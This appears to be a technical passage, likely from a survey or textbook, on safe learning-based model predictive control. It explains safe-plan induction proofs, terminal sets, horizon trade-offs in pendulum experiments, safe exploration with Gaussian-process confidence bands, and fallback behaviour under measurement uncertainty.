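*A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) compared plans that end in a set with plans that must end at a single point. Ending in a set was particularly helpful at short horizons, where a controller may need abrupt actions to reach a single point in only a few steps.

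### The algorithm and its proof

The algorithm of Koller and colleagues always keeps a complete safe plan in memory. It starts in the terminal set, with a stored plan that consists of $H$ uses of the backup controller. At every time step, it does the following:

1. Measure the state and search for a new plan whose predicted sets satisfy the safety limits and end in the terminal set.
2. If the search succeeds, store the new plan in place of the old one.
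3. If it fails, delete the action just used from the old plan and add the backup controller at the end.
4. Apply the first action of the stored plan, then update the model with the observed transition.

The proof is by induction and assumes that the one-step bound holds for every model the algorithm uses, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. The system starts in the terminal set, so the backup controller can keep it safe.

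Now suppose that the stored plan is safe at some time step, and the controller applies its first action. If the search then finds a new plan, the new ellipsoids contain the true trajectory, so this plan leads safely to the terminal set. If the search fails, the old ellipsoids still contain the true trajectory, so the remaining actions lead there, and the backup controller takes over afterwards. In both cases the stored plan is safe at the next step. By induction,

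$$\Pr\left(x_t \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and } u_t \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } t\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ contains the permitted actions. The guarantee covers unlimited operating time although every plan is short, because all the plans rely on the same one-step bounds.

The fallback has to include the old feedback rules and the old centres $c_t$. If the controller repeated only the planned actions $k_t$, the real system could leave the ellipsoids the controller had checked.

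This proof doesn't show that the search always succeeds, which Koller and colleagues say they can't guarantee without further assumptions, partly because their terminal set need not be invariant. Liu and colleagues prove recursive feasibility for known dynamics with random disturbances. They shift the old plan by one step, add an action that keeps the end of the plan in the terminal set, and show that the new plan satisfies all the constraints of the new problem.

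When the model changes during operation, the shifted plan may fail the new check even though it is safe. In their work on online learning, Prajapat and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the functions that lie inside every confidence band computed so far. New data can then only remove functions, so a plan that was safe for all the old functions is also safe for the remaining ones.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that when the terminal set changes over time, successive sets must be compatible as well as individually invariant. If the current plan ends in a state that the next terminal set excludes, the shifted plan is no longer feasible. Prajapat and colleagues therefore require that the terminal set never lose any states.

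### Where the first terminal set comes from

The induction needs a terminal set before the controller has explored anything. One way to get this set is to design a simple controller for a small region around a resting state and prove that it keeps the system inside that region.

The earlier example system is $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, with an error of at most 0.02 and actions between −0.15 and 0.15. The backup controller applies $u = -0.3x$. A state within $c$ of zero moves to within $0.9c + 0.02$ of zero in one step, which is no more than $c$ as long as $c \ge 0.2$. The action limit requires $c \le 0.5$, so any interval centered at zero with a half-width between 0.2 and 0.5 can serve as the terminal set.

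A backup controller that uses its full range of actions could hold the state within 0.65, beyond which the strongest correction cannot offset the worst error. The dissertation on robot navigation describes this largest possible set as the ideal terminal set. The work on co-optimising safety and performance uses reachability analysis to compute a certified safe set to use as the terminal set.

Koller and colleagues assume that a terminal set is given. In their pendulum experiment, the backup controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions for a linear model. The terminal set is a cautious inner approximation of the region in which this controller brings the pendulum upright. In the 2019 version, they also designed the controller from the true dynamics. An engineer who didn't know the pendulum's dynamics would have neither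 this set nor this controller, and Koller and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 paper that suitable sets and controllers are hard to find for general systems.

Later work makes the first set easier to obtain but always needs some prior knowledge. Prajapat and colleagues suggest sampling dynamics functions from the GP and looking for a common Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the resting state that decreases at every step under every sampled function. A system that starts below a given value of this measure then stays below it. This guarantee covers only the sampled functions, so a proof for the real system needs an additional argument. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) builds a terminal set from earlier predicted trajectories and enlarges it during operation, but it needs an initial safe trajectory.

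*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* uses its faster GP in the algorithm of Koller and colleagues and still assumes that a terminal set is given. For its pendulum, the set is a diamond in the plane of angle and angular velocity. The pendulum may lean by up to 20 degrees, but at that angle it must already be swinging back towards upright. When it is upright, its speed may be up to 0.8 radians per second in either direction. The longest plans have only 4 steps of 0.05 s, or 0.2 s in total.

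### How long the safety plan should be

A longer plan can reach states further from the terminal set and still return, but its last predicted set, which must fit inside the terminal set, is also larger. In the scalar system without feedback, a terminal set with a half-width of 0.5 allows at most 9 steps, and one with a half-width of 0.2 allows at most 6.

Koller and colleagues tested this trade-off on a simulated pendulum 0.5 metres long with a mass of 0.15 kg. The motor was too weak to hold the pendulum up beyond a certain angle. For the known physics, they used a linear model with too low a mass and no friction, and the GP started with 25 samples from inside the terminal set. The terminal set was the only limit on the state, so nothing else prevented a fall.

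In the first experiment, the researchers could place the pendulum in any state. In each round, the algorithm looked for the state and action with the largest predicted uncertainty among those that began a verified plan back to the terminal set. The researchers then measured how much information the collected samples gave about the unknown part of the dynamics.

- With a horizon of 1, the pendulum could go only one step outside the terminal set, and the information gained soon levelled off.
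- With a horizon of 4, the algorithm explored a much larger region and gathered the most information.
- With a horizon of 5, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that few informative plans passed, and exploration was too cautious.

Longer horizons yielded less information than shorter ones at first, but more once the model had improved. A second experiment, in which the pendulum continued from wherever the last action had left it, showed the same pattern. After 50 steps, horizons of 3 and 4 had yielded similar amounts of information. After 200 steps, a horizon of 4 had yielded clearly more than 3 and slightly more than 5. Koller and colleagues suggest adapting the horizon during operation, for example by extending it when the current one stops yielding new information.

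The best value, 4, is specific to this pendulum, its terminal set and $\beta = 2$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) found a similar trade-off at a different scale. It used a learned predictor of danger to correct a simulated robot's actions on flat and uneven ground, with horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. All four made the robot more robust. A horizon of 1 was short-sighted and 50 could be too cautious, while 25 gave the most consistent results. These findings are empirical and have no safety proof.

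### Collecting data that make longer plans verifiable

New data reduce the one-step error, so more plans stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. By the horizon formula, reducing this error extends an unstable system's horizon only slowly, so it works best when combined with feedback. Data can also enlarge the terminal set. If tests show that the car's brakes achieve at least 4.5 m/s² instead of 4, its stopping distance at 20 m/s falls from 50 to 44 metres.

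It is difficult to collect informative data without taking risks. Prajapat and colleagues solve this by treating the unknown dynamics pessimistically for safety and optimistically for exploration. Every plan must be safe and end in the terminal set for all functions inside the confidence bands. For at least one of these functions, the plan must also visit a state where the band is still wide.

The real system may not follow that function, so it may never reach the intended state, but it still produces useful data. If its trajectory stays close to the predicted one, it passes through states that are nearly as uncertain as the predicted ones. If it ends up far away, the prediction must have been wrong somewhere, which can happen only where the band was wide.

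Let $w$ be the full width of the band, and suppose the predicted trajectory visits a state where $w$ is at least

$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_w(\varepsilon_c + \bar w)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k.$$

The real trajectory then visits a state where the width $w$ is at least $\varepsilon_c$. Here $L_w$ bounds how quickly the width changes with the state, $L$ includes the effect of feedback, and $\bar w$ is the largest possible disturbance.

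The sum also shows why feedback matters for learning. With $L = 1.2$, $L_w = 0.2$, no disturbances and 31 steps, $\varepsilon_d$ is about 17,000 times $\varepsilon_c$, so the controller would have to aim for far more uncertainty than it could be sure of finding. If feedback lowers $L$ to 0.7, the ratio falls to about 3.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The RKHS norm of each part of the dynamics has a known bound, and the disturbances have a known maximum.
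- The dynamics, the policies and the width of the band are Lipschitz continuous.
- The initial terminal set is invariant with some margin to spare, and the controller can steer between any two of its states within a fixed time.
- The total information that data can provide grows slowly enough with the number of measurements.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system then stays safe at all times and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By that point, the controller can verify essentially every plan of the given length that is safe with a small margin and connected to the plans it could verify at the start. It may never find a safe plan that is separated from those initial plans by unsafe ones. Halving $\varepsilon_c$ makes the bound on the number of rounds at least four times as large.

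Learning the dynamics everywhere wastes time if the task depends on only part of them. A second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore stops exploring when the best reward that any function in the bands allows is close to a reward that the controller can guarantee. While exploring, it always keeps a verified way back to the terminal set but rarely has to use it, because it replans as soon as it has new measurements.

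Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated pendulum, a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four, all with a horizon of 31 steps. For the drone and the car, SageDynX's accumulated deviation from the path of a controller that knew the dynamics was about a tenth that of two baselines. One baseline never updated its model, and the other explored before pursuing the task. The researchers observed no violations with the drone or the car. Calculating one control sequence for the car took 32 ms on average, about half of its 60 ms time step.

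However, the experiments don't fully test the theorem. They used 15 sampled functions for the drone and the car and 50 for the pendulum, left out the extra margins that the sampling theory requires, and adjusted the number of samples until it seemed sufficient. The plans were also fixed action sequences without feedback.

Two other papers similarly combine exploration with invariant sets. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) proves recursive feasibility and a finite exploration time for recurrent networks, using a set of accepted states that can only grow. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) aims for safety at all future times, which requires a uniform GP bound. It states only a pointwise bound, but the usual formulas for $\beta$ that it refers to can provide a uniform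 one.

### When no plan passes or the state is uncertain

An optimiser may find no acceptable plan because none exists, because it gets stuck, or because it runs out of time. In all three cases, the algorithm of Koller and colleagues continues with the stored plan. After $H$ failures in a row, only the backup controller is left. The system remains safe but may make no progress on its task.

Frequent use of the fallback can also hurt performance. In the cart-pole experiment, results improved steadily over the episodes with safety plans of 1 or 2 steps but fluctuated more with plans of 3 or 4. Koller and colleagues suspect that longer safety plans allowed more aggressive manoeuvres, which the cart had to recover from.

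Overly wide error bounds can keep the system in its fallback permanently. Liu and colleagues point out that the allowed set may be empty if their error radius is too conservative. With soft constraints like UPSi's, the optimiser can still return a plan, but it may be unsafe.

The fallback offers less protection if the error bound is wrong. If a measured state falls outside its predicted ellipsoid, some assumption has failed, and the stored plan is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The backup controller remains safe inside the terminal set, because its safety there is assumed separately and doesn't depend on the GP's error bound.

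The algorithm also assumes that the controller has an exact measurement of the state when it plans. With inexact sensors, the prediction has to start from a set of possible states instead of a single point, which shortens the verifiable horizon. In the example with a growth factor of 1.2, an initial uncertainty of 0.05 reduces the number of verifiable steps from 9 to 7.

If the plan uses feedback, enlarging the starting set doesn't fully account for measurement error, because each correction depends on a new inexact measurement. With $K = -0.3$ and measurement errors of up to 0.05, the corrections can be wrong by 0.015 at every step, so the error bound levels off at 0.35 instead of 0.2. The backup controller uses the same sensors, so the terminal set has to allow for their errors too.

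The guarantee for unlimited time also requires that the measurement error never exceed its bound. If the sensor noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step, it will eventually exceed any fixed bound. The controller can then guarantee safety only for a limited operating time, and part of the accepted risk $\delta$ must cover the chance that the noise exceeds the bound during that time.
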